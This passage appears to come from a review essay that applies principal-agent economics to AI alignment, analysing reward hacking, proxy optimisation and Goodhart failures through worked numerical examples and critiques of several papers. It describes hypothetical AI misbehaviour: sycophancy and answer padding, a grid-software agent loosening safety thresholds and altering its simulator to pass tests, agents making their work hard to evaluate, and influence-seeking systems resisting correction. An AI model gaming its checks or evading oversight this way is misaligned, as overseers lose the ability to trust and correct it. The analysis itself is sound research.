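Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. In their version an output has *N* qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation rewards only *K* of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which could be computing time, and more effort improves each quality at a diminishing rate. The principal gives quality *i* a weight of $w_i$, and the evaluation gives it a reward of $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

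$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \quad \text{for a measured quality}$$

$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda) w_i \quad \text{for an unmeasured one}$$

Wang and Huang call these the effective weights. The alignment gap, *λ*, is the degree to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's objective. At 0 it would ignore the evaluation, and at 1 it would care about nothing else. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true one:

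$$D_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose the principal values three qualities equally, with weights of 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation rewards the first at 2 and the second at 1, and doesn't measure the third. With *λ* at 0.5, the effective weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The agent does best when an extra unit of effort would gain it the same amount on any quality. With square roots, this means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

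| Quality | Reward | Index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 64% |
| Second | 1 | 1.0 | 33% | 29% |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 33% | 7% |

The third quality gets about a fifth of the effort it should. Yet with a budget of 1, the total value to the principal falls only from 1.73 to 1.60, about 7%. The loss is small because the first units of effort on any quality are the most productive, and the agent still supplies some of them. The principal loses 0.3% when *λ* is 0.1 and 19% when it is 0.9.

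Wang and Huang use the index to explain familiar faults in chatbots. If raters have trouble telling an unwelcome truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward model overweights user satisfaction, and the trained model flatters users. If ratings rise with length, the trained model pads its answers. They propose computing the index before deployment by working out how a reward model's score changes with each quality and asking people how much each one matters.

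It is hard to isolate how accuracy affects a reward model's score, because the model takes text as its input and has no separate input for accuracy. A developer would have to write answers that differ only in accuracy. She would also need *λ*, which Wang and Huang suggest estimating by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But if training has taught a model to pad its answers, it may pad them in both conditions, and she would find no difference.

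### What the index can and can't predict

The central theorem is that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the principal wants. This part of the proof is valid when every quality gets some effort. The result is Holmström and Milgrom's conclusion in a new setting, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, and they present the index as their new contribution.

They also claim, incorrectly, that when the qualities share the same production function, a measured quality with an index above 1 gets more effort than the principal would want. If the three qualities stay equal and *λ* stays at 0.5, but the rewards change to 5 and 1.2, the effective weights become 3, 1.1 and 0.5, and effort splits 86%, 12% and 2%. The second quality has an index of 1.1 but gets only about a third of its ideal share, because the first quality's reward is large enough to draw effort away from the other two.

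The proof shows that a quality with a higher effective weight gets more effort than one with a lower weight, but it doesn't establish whether any quality gets more than its ideal share. In the square-root example, a quality gets too much effort only if its index exceeds the root mean square of all three indices, which is 1.08 with the original rewards and 1.87 with the new ones. A quality with an index below 1 can also get too much effort. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the first quality has an index of 0.95 and gets 62% of the effort. Even the ranking requires the principal to value the qualities equally. A developer could still use the index to see which qualities the evaluation favours, by comparing it across qualities instead of with 1.

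In the example, wider measurement and a smaller *λ* are substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less valuable. Adding a reward of 1 for the second quality, where before only the first had a reward, cuts the principal's loss from 13% to 7% when *λ* is 0.5, but only from 0.5% to 0.3% when *λ* is 0.1. Wang and Huang call the two complements, but the inequality they give for this claim also implies substitutes, because in it poor coverage does more harm as *λ* rises. If the two are substitutes more generally, better evaluation helps most with the agents that care least about the principal's objective.

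### Is the distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang base their claim that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" on axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny. One axiom is that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it evaluates. But the principal's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all *N* qualities, and an evaluation equal to this number would satisfy the axiom and cause no distortion. The distortion comes from a further assumption that some qualities earn no reward. This is plausible for most real evaluations, but it doesn't follow from their being finite.

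The loss can also be zero when an unmeasured quality isn't worth any effort. Suppose effort $e$ produces output $\log(1+e)$, the effort budget is 1, and the principal gives a measured quality a weight of 10 and an unmeasured one a weight of 1. She would want all the effort to go to the first, and an agent that earns a reward of 10 for it does that. Even an unavoidable loss can be tiny, like the 0.3% loss above.

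A second theorem concerns agents with many tools, such as a web browser, a database and a code editor. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and that a fixed fraction *α* of all pairs of tools adds another, because the agent has to pass information correctly from one to the other. With *T* tools, the number of qualities is at least

$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

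Suppose *α* is 1 and the developer can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, she covers 50 of 55 qualities, or 91%. With 100 tools, she covers 500 of 5,050, or about 10%, and with 1,000 tools, about 1%. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools.

The result depends on *α* staying fixed as the number of tools, *T*, grows. Wang and Huang defend a positive *α* by arguing that tools that never interact would offer no advantage in combination. But *α* can shrink while the tools keep interacting. If each tool exchanges information with five others regardless of *T*, there are 2.5*T* interacting pairs, so a budget proportional to *T* grows as fast as the number of pairs. Engineers often design software this way.

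Coverage by count can also differ greatly from coverage by value. If the 4,550 unchecked qualities in the 100-tool system together account for 1% of the value, the evaluation covers 10% of the qualities but 99% of the value. The unchecked qualities could equally account for most of the value. The SQL database in SpecBench, for example, failed because its parts couldn't work together. But in the same experiments, tests that ran many features at once caught such failures without a separate test for every pair. Wang and Huang are right to object that an end-to-end judge with a single score controls only one direction of improvement, but that is the direction the principal wants if the score weights the qualities roughly as she does.

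### When the loss has no limit

In the three-quality example, the principal's loss is limited. Even if *λ* rises to 1, so that the third quality gets no effort, she still gets 1.34 out of a possible 1.73, because no quality can fall below zero and the other two count in full.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* removes this protection. In its model, the principal cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. The agent's proxy rewards only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

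Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles on the state with the highest proxy score, every unrewarded attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

The paper's main example is a content recommendation system. The principal values the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. The agent can raise the total to 20 by making all four equal to 5, and up to this point the proxy works well. But the agent keeps increasing the proxy until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

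That is a limited loss, because pushing an attribute below zero would free no further resources in this example. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a simpler case that can be extended to show how the loss grows without limit. The principal cares about the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the world can supply only combinations for which

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best total is 6.64, with happiness and beauty both at 3.32. An agent rewarded only for happiness pushes beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. With a floor of −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, and the total falls to −5.7. With a floor of −100, the total is −95.7. Happiness can never rise above 4.32, so as the floor drops, the agent gives up more and more beauty for almost no extra happiness.

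Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general when two conditions hold. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than any given level of value. (The set of feasible states that reach a given level must be compact.) This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources, than the last. The second is that some unrewarded attribute has a low enough minimum. If both hold, an agent that fully optimises any proxy which leaves out even one attribute eventually takes the principal below whatever level of value she names.

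The theorem also assumes that every attribute always uses up resources. In practice, an unrewarded attribute may help to produce a rewarded one. If people stop watching when a community turns hostile, an agent that maximises viewing time has a reason to protect well-being. The model leaves out such effects, so it probably overstates the harm where the things people care about support each other.

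### Better conditions for proxy failure

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because it doesn't guarantee that the principal ends up worse off than she started. Happiness and beauty satisfy it, but if both start at 2 and beauty can't fall below 0, the agent raises their total from 4 to 4.25. It's too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Squeezing the principal's value into a range from 0 to 1, without changing which states she prefers, makes the condition fail even though the agent makes the same bad trades as before.

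The second complaint partly changes the question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell want to know when the loss is unlimited, and it can't be if value has a lower limit. Neth wants to know when there is a loss at all, and proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in the best feasible states, at least one unrewarded attribute is above its floor. Full optimisation of the proxy then misses the best outcome.
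- Actual Balance: some unrewarded attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Full optimisation then leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing.

If happiness and beauty start at 3 each, Actual Balance holds, because the total is 6 today and can't exceed 4.25 once beauty is at 0. If they start at 2 each, only Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance is easier to apply because the principal has to rank states but not put numbers on them. It also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because once the agent is certain to drive an attribute to its floor, the condition only adds that this would be worse than the present. It is still useful because it gives the principal a concrete question to ask about each attribute she leaves out.

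Neth also measures the loss from a proxy in two ways. Ideal loss compares the result with the best possible state, and actual loss compares it with the present. In the example with a floor of 0, the ideal loss is 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 from a start of 3 and 3, and −0.25 (a gain) from a start of 2 and 2. An agent can therefore improve on the present and still miss most of the available gain. Finding and optimising the true objective is worthwhile if the value given up to do so is less than 2.4.

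Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the principal gains if the agent keeps all the unrewarded attributes constant. She can also gain by updating the proxy before the agent has moved far, so that it always rewards the attributes she currently values most per unit of resource. Updating works only if the agent doesn't destroy resources needlessly. Without that assumption, the best outcome she can guarantee comes from switching the agent off at once.

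Neth points out that these remedies require her to measure the things she used a proxy to avoid measuring. A less demanding rule is to stop as soon as total value falls. She then needs to know only whether it is rising or falling, but she has to notice a fall in time and tell whether the agent caused it.

### Noise, luck and extreme scores

These models describe an agent that reallocates resources. A developer may instead select the highest-scoring outputs from a large batch. In that case, a mediocre proxy stays useful if scores and quality are jointly normal, but it can become useless if large errors in the scores are common.

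Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an independent error. In one case the error follows the same bell curve, and in the other it has a heavy tail, exceeding any *x* above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. The average quality of the outputs that pass a given score is then as follows.

| Score above | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
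|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

If quality and error both follow bell curves, an error of 20 is so rare that an output scoring 20 most likely has both high quality and a fairly large error. If the error has a heavy tail instead, one output in 400 has an error of at least 20, while practically none has a quality near 20, so selecting for high scores improves quality by almost nothing.

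Selection also does no damage if errors are independent of quality. A better output is then always more likely to pass a threshold than a worse one, so the chosen outputs can't be worse than average. They can be worse only if large errors go together with low quality. A shared resource creates this link, because the agent raises the score by taking resources from what the score doesn't measure. The heavy-tail results are therefore better at explaining why selection can fail to help than at explaining how it could cause a catastrophe.

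The bell-curve result can also fail when errors depend on quality. Suppose a judge makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary outputs, whose quality is between −1 and 1, and no errors on any others. This judge is more accurate than one that makes such errors on everything. But as the threshold rises, the average quality of the chosen outputs levels off at 1, whereas with the less accurate judge it keeps rising. This happens because errors still lift some of the many ordinary outputs over the threshold but no longer lift any excellent ones. A developer therefore needs to know which outputs a judge's errors affect as well as how large the errors are.

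### What capability adds

In Wang and Huang's main model, a more capable agent is good for the principal. If the effort budget quadruples in the three-quality example, every quality doubles and so does the principal's total, though she still loses 7% relative to the ideal.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about agents with what they call a consequentialist objective, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a change accepted, and would be even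 less likely to cause a blackout.

They define a catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold *v*. The threshold lies between the value of an agent that knows nothing and does little, and the much lower value of a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal. The theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the principal's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{a}\left[v \log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

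*u* is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and *a* is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. With *v* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.001, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A rater who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons.

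That is a lot of rating, but it is possible. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far greater. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some proved unattainable. But the bracket depends on how many bits it takes to find some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and nobody has measured that. If one in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description.

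The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, so a proxy could correctly rate one blackout as bad and still contain no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that a group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome, but to show this they assume that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. For a broad group such as "the power stays on", *a* could be close to 1, and the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem shows that capability can make a harmless error in the proxy dangerous, but it doesn't establish that safe objectives are unattainable.

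A further theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, restores the case for the small bonus. In this theorem, the agent maximises its proxy score minus a penalty for straying from harmless default behaviour. If some default policies are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and strength of optimisation leave the principal better off than the default. The theorem doesn't show how to find either.

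*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit optimisation as a matter of principle, because nobody can predict the point at which it turns harmful. It regards severe failure as the plausible default because the conditions for avoiding it are narrow. However, the conditions for unlimited loss are also specific, and a developer can sometimes watch for the turning point even if she can't predict it. The paper also stresses that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. This somewhat weakens the case for collapse, since the theorems in which unrewarded attributes fall to their minimum describe an agent that has completely optimised its proxy.

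The agent may also interfere with the measure. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from improving it, and that extra capability could then make the principal worse off. They acknowledge that their argument for this is only partial.

### Mild distortion and collapse

How much the principal loses depends first on whether she can do without what the proxy leaves out. If the agent in the three-quality example responds only to its rewards, it puts nothing into the unrewarded third quality. The principal then loses 23% of her value if that value is the sum of the qualities, but all of it if she needs all three, so that her value is their product.

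The principal can lose more than everything she had only if an unrewarded attribute can fall far below its present level and the agent gains something by lowering it. The agent must also be capable enough to do this, and must keep optimising after the gains on the proxy have become trivial. If any of these conditions is missing, the loss is limited. Diminishing returns alone don't limit it. They protected the principal in the three-quality example, where neglect could only reduce a quality to zero, but they made things worse in the happiness and beauty example, where the agent gave up more and more of one for smaller and smaller gains in the other.

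The same gap between proxy and objective could be tolerable in the compiler and disastrous in the grid software, because the worst outcomes differ. The lookup table that passed as a C compiler was a total failure, but a developer who discovered the problem before relying on the program could throw it away and lose only what she had spent. In the grid, a blackout can cost far more than the agent could ever save by preventing outages.

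## Theory: how far a trained model resembles a hired agent

The multitask models were first written to describe employees. The versions for AI keep the assumption that the agent works out what each action would earn and chooses the best one, which may not be how a trained model works. People who apply the theory anyway mainly argue that a reward function leaves gaps much as an employment contract does, and that the problems of designing the two share a formal structure.

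### Gaps in contracts and reward functions

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. In their example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk round it.

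No contract can list every case. If twenty yes-or-no circumstances affect a job, such as whether there is a vase or whether a child is in the room, they combine in more than a million ways. The employer won't have thought of some of these combinations, and others would cost more to describe than they are worth. In others, she knows what she wants but can't state it in terms a court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons.

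People have ways to fill gaps in a contract. Courts read unwritten terms into it, such as a duty to take reasonable care. The worker knows from social norms that people dislike broken vases. If something comes up that neither side foresaw, the two sides can renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that connect their instructions to this legal and social structure, as people do.

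Language models already have part of what this requires. They learn from text in which people take care of other people's belongings, so they can usually state the unwritten term if asked. But the worker also has reasons to respect it, including what his colleagues would think of him. Training that rewards moving boxes and ignores broken vases could make a model less careful without removing its knowledge of the norm.

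Retraining is the closest thing to renegotiation. After the robot breaks the first vase, the developer can change the reward function without the robot's consent. Much of the economics of incomplete contracts is about who gets to decide in cases the contract omits, and here the developer has the right to decide in all of them, at least formally. But retraining can only fix gaps she has noticed, so it suits mistakes that are tolerable if they happen once.

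### The same structure, but not the same solutions

LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that the alignment problem and the principal-agent problem have the same formal structure and are not just analogous. His reason is that both combine delegation with hidden information and a possible conflict of aims.

LaCroix considers the missing information the real cause. In the standard model, a principal who could see everything could write a contract that made even an agent with opposed aims do what she wanted. Missing information can also make two parties fail when they want the same thing. In LaCroix's example, a principal picks a number, and both players win only if the agent guesses it. If there are ten numbers and they can't communicate, they lose 90% of the time.

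In his 2026 paper, LaCroix turns the claim into a definition. An alignment problem can arise whenever the system's objective function differs from the principal's true objective, or one side has information the other lacks. He also asks who the principal is. A police department may be satisfied with software that sends officers wherever past arrests were most common, but the residents of those areas are affected most and have the least chance to correct the software.

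In the 2026 paper, LaCroix also distinguishes human agents, who bring their own values to the job, from AI systems, which he says have only the objectives that people program into them. He concludes that conflicting aims alone don't cause a problem between people, because a well-informed principal can address them in the contract, but that a wrong objective alone can cause one with an AI system.

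This difference limits what we can infer from the shared structure. An employer chooses a pay scheme to suit a worker's existing preferences. In LaCroix's account of AI, the objective function is both the preferences and the pay scheme, so there are no separate preferences for the pay scheme to act on. Most theorems about incentives depend on how the agent responds to pay, which the definition doesn't cover. LaCroix accepts that problems with the same structure don't necessarily have the same solutions.

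The claim that AI systems have only the objectives people give them is also doubtful. Developers write the reward function, but a model may form other aims in training. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites simulated tests in which models appeared to pursue goals that nobody had assigned. If such goals are common, a trained model is more like an employee than LaCroix suggests.

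### What an employment model assumes

A gold-mining example from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, with the cost of effort changed, shows what the theory needs. The owner of a mine can't see whether her miner works hard. Hard work costs him the equivalent of 30 dollars and gives a two-in-three chance of a find worth 2,000. Slacking costs him nothing and gives a one-in-three chance. Without a find, the mine yields 500. If his pay doesn't depend on the result, he slacks, and even if she pays him nothing the owner makes only 1,000 on average. Suppose she offers a bonus *b* for a find. He works hard if

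$$\tfrac{2}{3}b - 30 \ge \tfrac{1}{3}b$$

so a bonus of 90 is just enough. The owner then makes 1,440 on average. The following assumptions make this work.

| Assumption | The miner | A trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences exist before the job | He already likes money and dislikes effort | Training shapes whatever preferences it has |
| Outside option | He can work elsewhere | It cannot leave |
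| Payment that the agent values | He wants the 90 | It may never observe its reward |
| Costly effort | Hard work costs him 30 | No known cost to the model itself |
| Risk aversion | He may prefer a steady wage | Standard training maximises average reward |
| Punishment | He fears losing the job | Retraining works whether or not it fears anything |
| A principal who understands the task | The owner knows the odds and his options | Often false for capable systems |
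| Enforceable law | A court would make her pay the bonus | The developer's technical control replaces the court |

A trained model differs most from a hired agent in how it gets its preferences. An employer has to work with the preferences of the people she can hire, whereas a developer can try to give the model the preferences she wants. This would make aligning a model easier than managing an employee if the developer could tell which preferences she had produced.

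The outside option sets the least that an agent will accept. The miner's expected bonus is 60 and his effort costs 30, so if he could earn nothing elsewhere, he gets an agency rent of 30. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him 30 for hard work and keep 1,470. The rent puzzled Wei Dai, a commenter on Carlier and Davidson (2020), *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, who expected competition for the job to remove it. In the gold mine example, the miner keeps the rent because he has no money. If he could pay the owner 30 for the job, his rent would disappear and he would still work hard. A rival without money can't outbid him by accepting a smaller bonus, because the rival would then slack.

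AI systems own nothing either, but they don't usually collect anything that could count as a rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages in the models, and that the rent would be whatever a system can divert to its own purposes. They also note that a system may have no way to save what it gains if its operator switches it off after each job.

The theory of misdirected effort carries over to language models better than the theory of shirking. The miner shirks because work is unpleasant, and nobody has shown that longer computation is unpleasant for a language model. A developer can train one to prefer short answers, though, which may look like laziness. Wang and Huang's multitask model assumes only that an agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among tasks, and a language model's computing time can be as limited as a teacher's day.

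Risk aversion explains why employers don't sell the job to the worker. A rich miner who didn't mind risk could pay the owner 1,470 for the mine's output and would then work hard for himself. Most people would want some insurance, so employers offer a steady wage and accept a weaker incentive. A noisy reward causes a different problem in training, where the developer needs four times as many attempts to halve the error in her estimate of a behaviour's average score.

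A threat of dismissal deters the miner because he looks ahead and wants to keep his rent. Retraining corrects a model's bad behaviour whether or not the model looks ahead or wants anything, so it doesn't necessarily deter that behaviour.

Economists usually assume that courts enforce whatever the parties to a contract agree. Since developers don't sign contracts with their models, a commenter on Carlier and Davidson proposed treating "contract" as a metaphor for the model's motivation. Under this reading, enforcement is automatic because a system acts on the motivation it has. The problem is then whether the model has the motivation the developer intended.

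Carlier and Davidson argue that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using the systems. Another commenter objects that this assumes both that people find out in time and that the losses outweigh the benefits. People might well keep using a system that cheats them a little.

In optimal delegation, a branch of the theory without wages, the principal decides which actions the agent may take and lets it choose among them. This is close to running a model in a restricted computing environment. As Carlier and Davidson point out, the theory assumes that the restrictions hold, so it can't show whether they would hold against a capable system.

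### Is reward a payment?

The most basic objection is to the comparison between reward and wages. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a model, rather than being something the model receives and values. Common reinforcement learning algorithms use reward to adjust the model's weights. A robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin may end up seeking out litter without having any concept of reward. Turner leaves open the possibility that a model could come to aim at reward, but argues that training with reward doesn't guarantee it.

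The miner responds to a bonus as soon as he hears about it, but training can reinforce only what the model has done. Suppose a model would try a certain shortcut once in 10,000 attempts and the training run has 1,000 attempts. There is a 90% chance that the model never tries the shortcut, in which case the reward for it has no effect, whatever its size. A hired programmer who knew about the shortcut and the reward could use the shortcut on the first day.

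The economist Milton Friedman answered objections of this kind in 1953 by arguing that a theory may treat expert billiards players as if they solved equations, provided it predicts their shots. A utility function can describe an agent's choices, whatever produces them, as long as they meet a few consistency conditions. For example, an agent that chooses A over B and B over C must also choose A over C. Biologists often model animals as if they maximised the energy they get from foraging, because natural selection tends to remove those that forage badly.

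Training also selects for behaviour that scores well. After enough training, a model may act as if it wanted a high score in the situations that training covered. That is enough for the results about misdirected effort to hold. Whether models actually choose consistently has to be tested in experiments.

The as-if reply can't cover situations that training left out, because many different objectives fit the same observed behavior. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level, and it behaved as if it wanted the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Similarly, if passing the tests and doing what the user asked required the same program throughout a coding model's training, its behavior in training can't show which it will do when the tests are wrong.

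The reply also doesn't explain what happens when the principal changes the pay. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so doubling the reward for accuracy changes nothing until the next round of training. The developer could mention the new reward in the prompt, but whether the model responded would depend on how it had learned to treat such statements. Economists use their models mainly to predict how behaviour changes with incentives. For AI systems, they can more safely use these economic models to predict what behaviour a given reward will produce after a lot of training.

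### The theory's record with people

An as-if theory should be judged by its predictions, and those of principal-agent theory have a mixed record. There is good evidence that incentives can raise output. Edward Lazear studied an American company that replaced car windscreens and switched its fitters from hourly pay to payment per windscreen in the 1990s. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this came from the same people doing more, and much of the rest from changes in who worked there. The theory also predicts that if workers dislike risk, employers will offer smaller bonuses where results depend more on luck. Canice Prendergast's review *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) found little support for this. Studies of executives had conflicting results, and in franchising, incentives were often stronger where risk was higher.

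Prendergast's explanation is that in a predictable business the owner knows what the worker should do, so she can give orders and check that he follows them, but in an unpredictable one she doesn't know, so she lets him decide and pays for results. If AI developers do the same, they will rely most on rewarding results for the tasks they understand least, where a proxy is probably hardest to get right.

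Payment can also displace the norms that fill the gaps in a contract. In a field experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the parents came to see lateness as a service with a price. An incentive can therefore fail even with people who value the money, if it changes how they understand the relationship.

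### Would a very capable agent ruin its principal?

The most prominent dispute over applying the theory to AI concerns catastrophe. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. People give them more and more influence, and by the time the proxies no longer match what people want, nobody can change course. In the other, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while this helps them, until some shock sets off many failures at once.

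Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that he knew of nothing in the economics of agency that supports such an outcome. He expects rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the activity. If AI doubles what people can do, they may lose twice as much to imperfect agents, but they also gain twice as much. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child is worse off with cleverer ones.

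In the comments on the post, Christiano answered that the standard models assume both a perfectly rational principal and a perfectly rational agent, so they can't show what happens when only the agent is clever. He also changed the example to one in which the child ruler suffers when a neighbouring ruler gets cleverer ministers, because to keep up she has to defer more and more to her own ministers. Hanson replied that models with less rational principals exist and don't show large extra rents, and he asked for a concrete model that does.

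In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that advisers sometimes depose child rulers, a betrayal that economists seldom count as an agency problem. A commenter on his post noted that the relevant comparison is with adult rulers. If advisers depose both equally often, a gap in ability between principal and agent may not make betrayal more likely.

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the literature, consulted economists and asked Christiano what he meant. They concluded that he and Hanson were mostly discussing different losses. Christiano expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents, which gradually make them rich and influential. Suppose people's wealth rises from 100 to 300 while AI systems' wealth rises from nothing to 900. People are three times as rich but hold only a quarter of the total, and they may lose what they have if they come into conflict with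 the AI systems. Principal-agent theory can help estimate the rents, but it can't predict what agents will do with them, including whether they will use them to harm the principal.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who mainly wants people to live comfortably may be content for them to have a smaller share of a much richer world, provided the law protects their property. Christiano cares about who shapes the long-term future, and he doubts that property rights are secure enough, particularly in space. The first half of his scenario also faces a historical objection. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson cite, observed that people have pursued more proxies, and pursued them harder, since the industrial revolution, and that life has kept improving.

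The theory is even less informative about accidents in which a capable system does something its principal never imagined. Suppose the miner can also use dynamite, which costs him 10, always produces a find, and floods the owner's house, causing her 100,000 in damage. An owner who has never heard of dynamite offers the usual bonus of 90. The miner would gain 80 from dynamite and 30 from hard work, so he uses the dynamite, and she loses 98,090. If she had known about it, she would have offered no bonus and made 1,000.

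Standard models assume that the principal knows this. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that a rational principal in these models never does worse than she would by refusing to delegate, so the models rule out this kind of disaster from the start. Carlier and Davidson describe such accidents as cases of very high agency rents, but the miner's rent rises only from 30 to 80. The agent's gain can be small even when the principal's loss is enormous, so proving that rents stay modest would not show that the harm is limited.

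Models like this are easy to write, which is partly why economists rarely do so. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusion follows immediately once the modeller assumes that the principal has overlooked a harmful action. The disagreement is over whether developers will overlook one, which the model assumes. Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks that simple terms in the objective would prevent harmful actions. A principal-agent model couldn't show whether his list of terms was complete.

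Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A moderator of the forum where they published noted that they hadn't described how they searched, so there may be others. If such papers are rare, the lack of bad results for clever agents is only weak evidence that clever agents are safe. The existing results are also hard to generalise, because small changes in the assumptions can completely change the best contract. These problems weaken Hanson's argument but don't support Christiano's. Among later work, Marklund and colleagues' theorem on capable agents with flawed objectives is perhaps closest to the model Hanson asked for, though it relies on strong assumptions.

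Hanson's argument also concerns the typical agent, but a single atypical one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a thousand systems each independently have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding something like the dynamite, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, even though the average system would still be a good employee.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asks why people wouldn't correct the proxies once they noticed the damage. He lists five obstacles that could prevent this: competitive pressure to keep using the systems, lobbying by those who profit from them, doubt about whether things are getting worse, dependence on the systems, and resistance by the systems themselves. He draws a comparison with the British colonisation of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns because his rivals had them. Trade with the British made the Māori better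 off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and war followed. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, expects dependence and resistance to matter most. Only resistance requires AI systems with aims of their own, so the other four obstacles could apply even if a trained model is nothing like a hired agent.

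## Theory: audits and penalties as a game

An agent that responds to incentives will game a proxy if it gains more by doing so than it expects to lose when somebody catches it. Economists explain crime with the same calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time. If he is indifferent to risk, the offence pays when

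$$\text{gain} > q \times \text{penalty}$$

where *q* is the chance of detection. With a gain of 10, a 5% chance of detection and a fine of 100, the expected fine is only 5, so the offence pays. Raising the chance to 20% or the fine to 400 would make the expected fine 20 and deter him.

Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only moves it from one person to another. Becker therefore shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and fine those few enormously. He doubts that real offenders are indifferent to risk, because the estimates he had for seven serious crimes suggested that they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

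Rare checks with huge penalties can fail in AI training, even though they look even more attractive there because a penalty is just a number that the developer subtracts from the reward. A model learns only from the penalties it receives. If each bad answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being penalized, and the model gives 500 bad answers during training, there is a 61% chance that it never receives a penalty.

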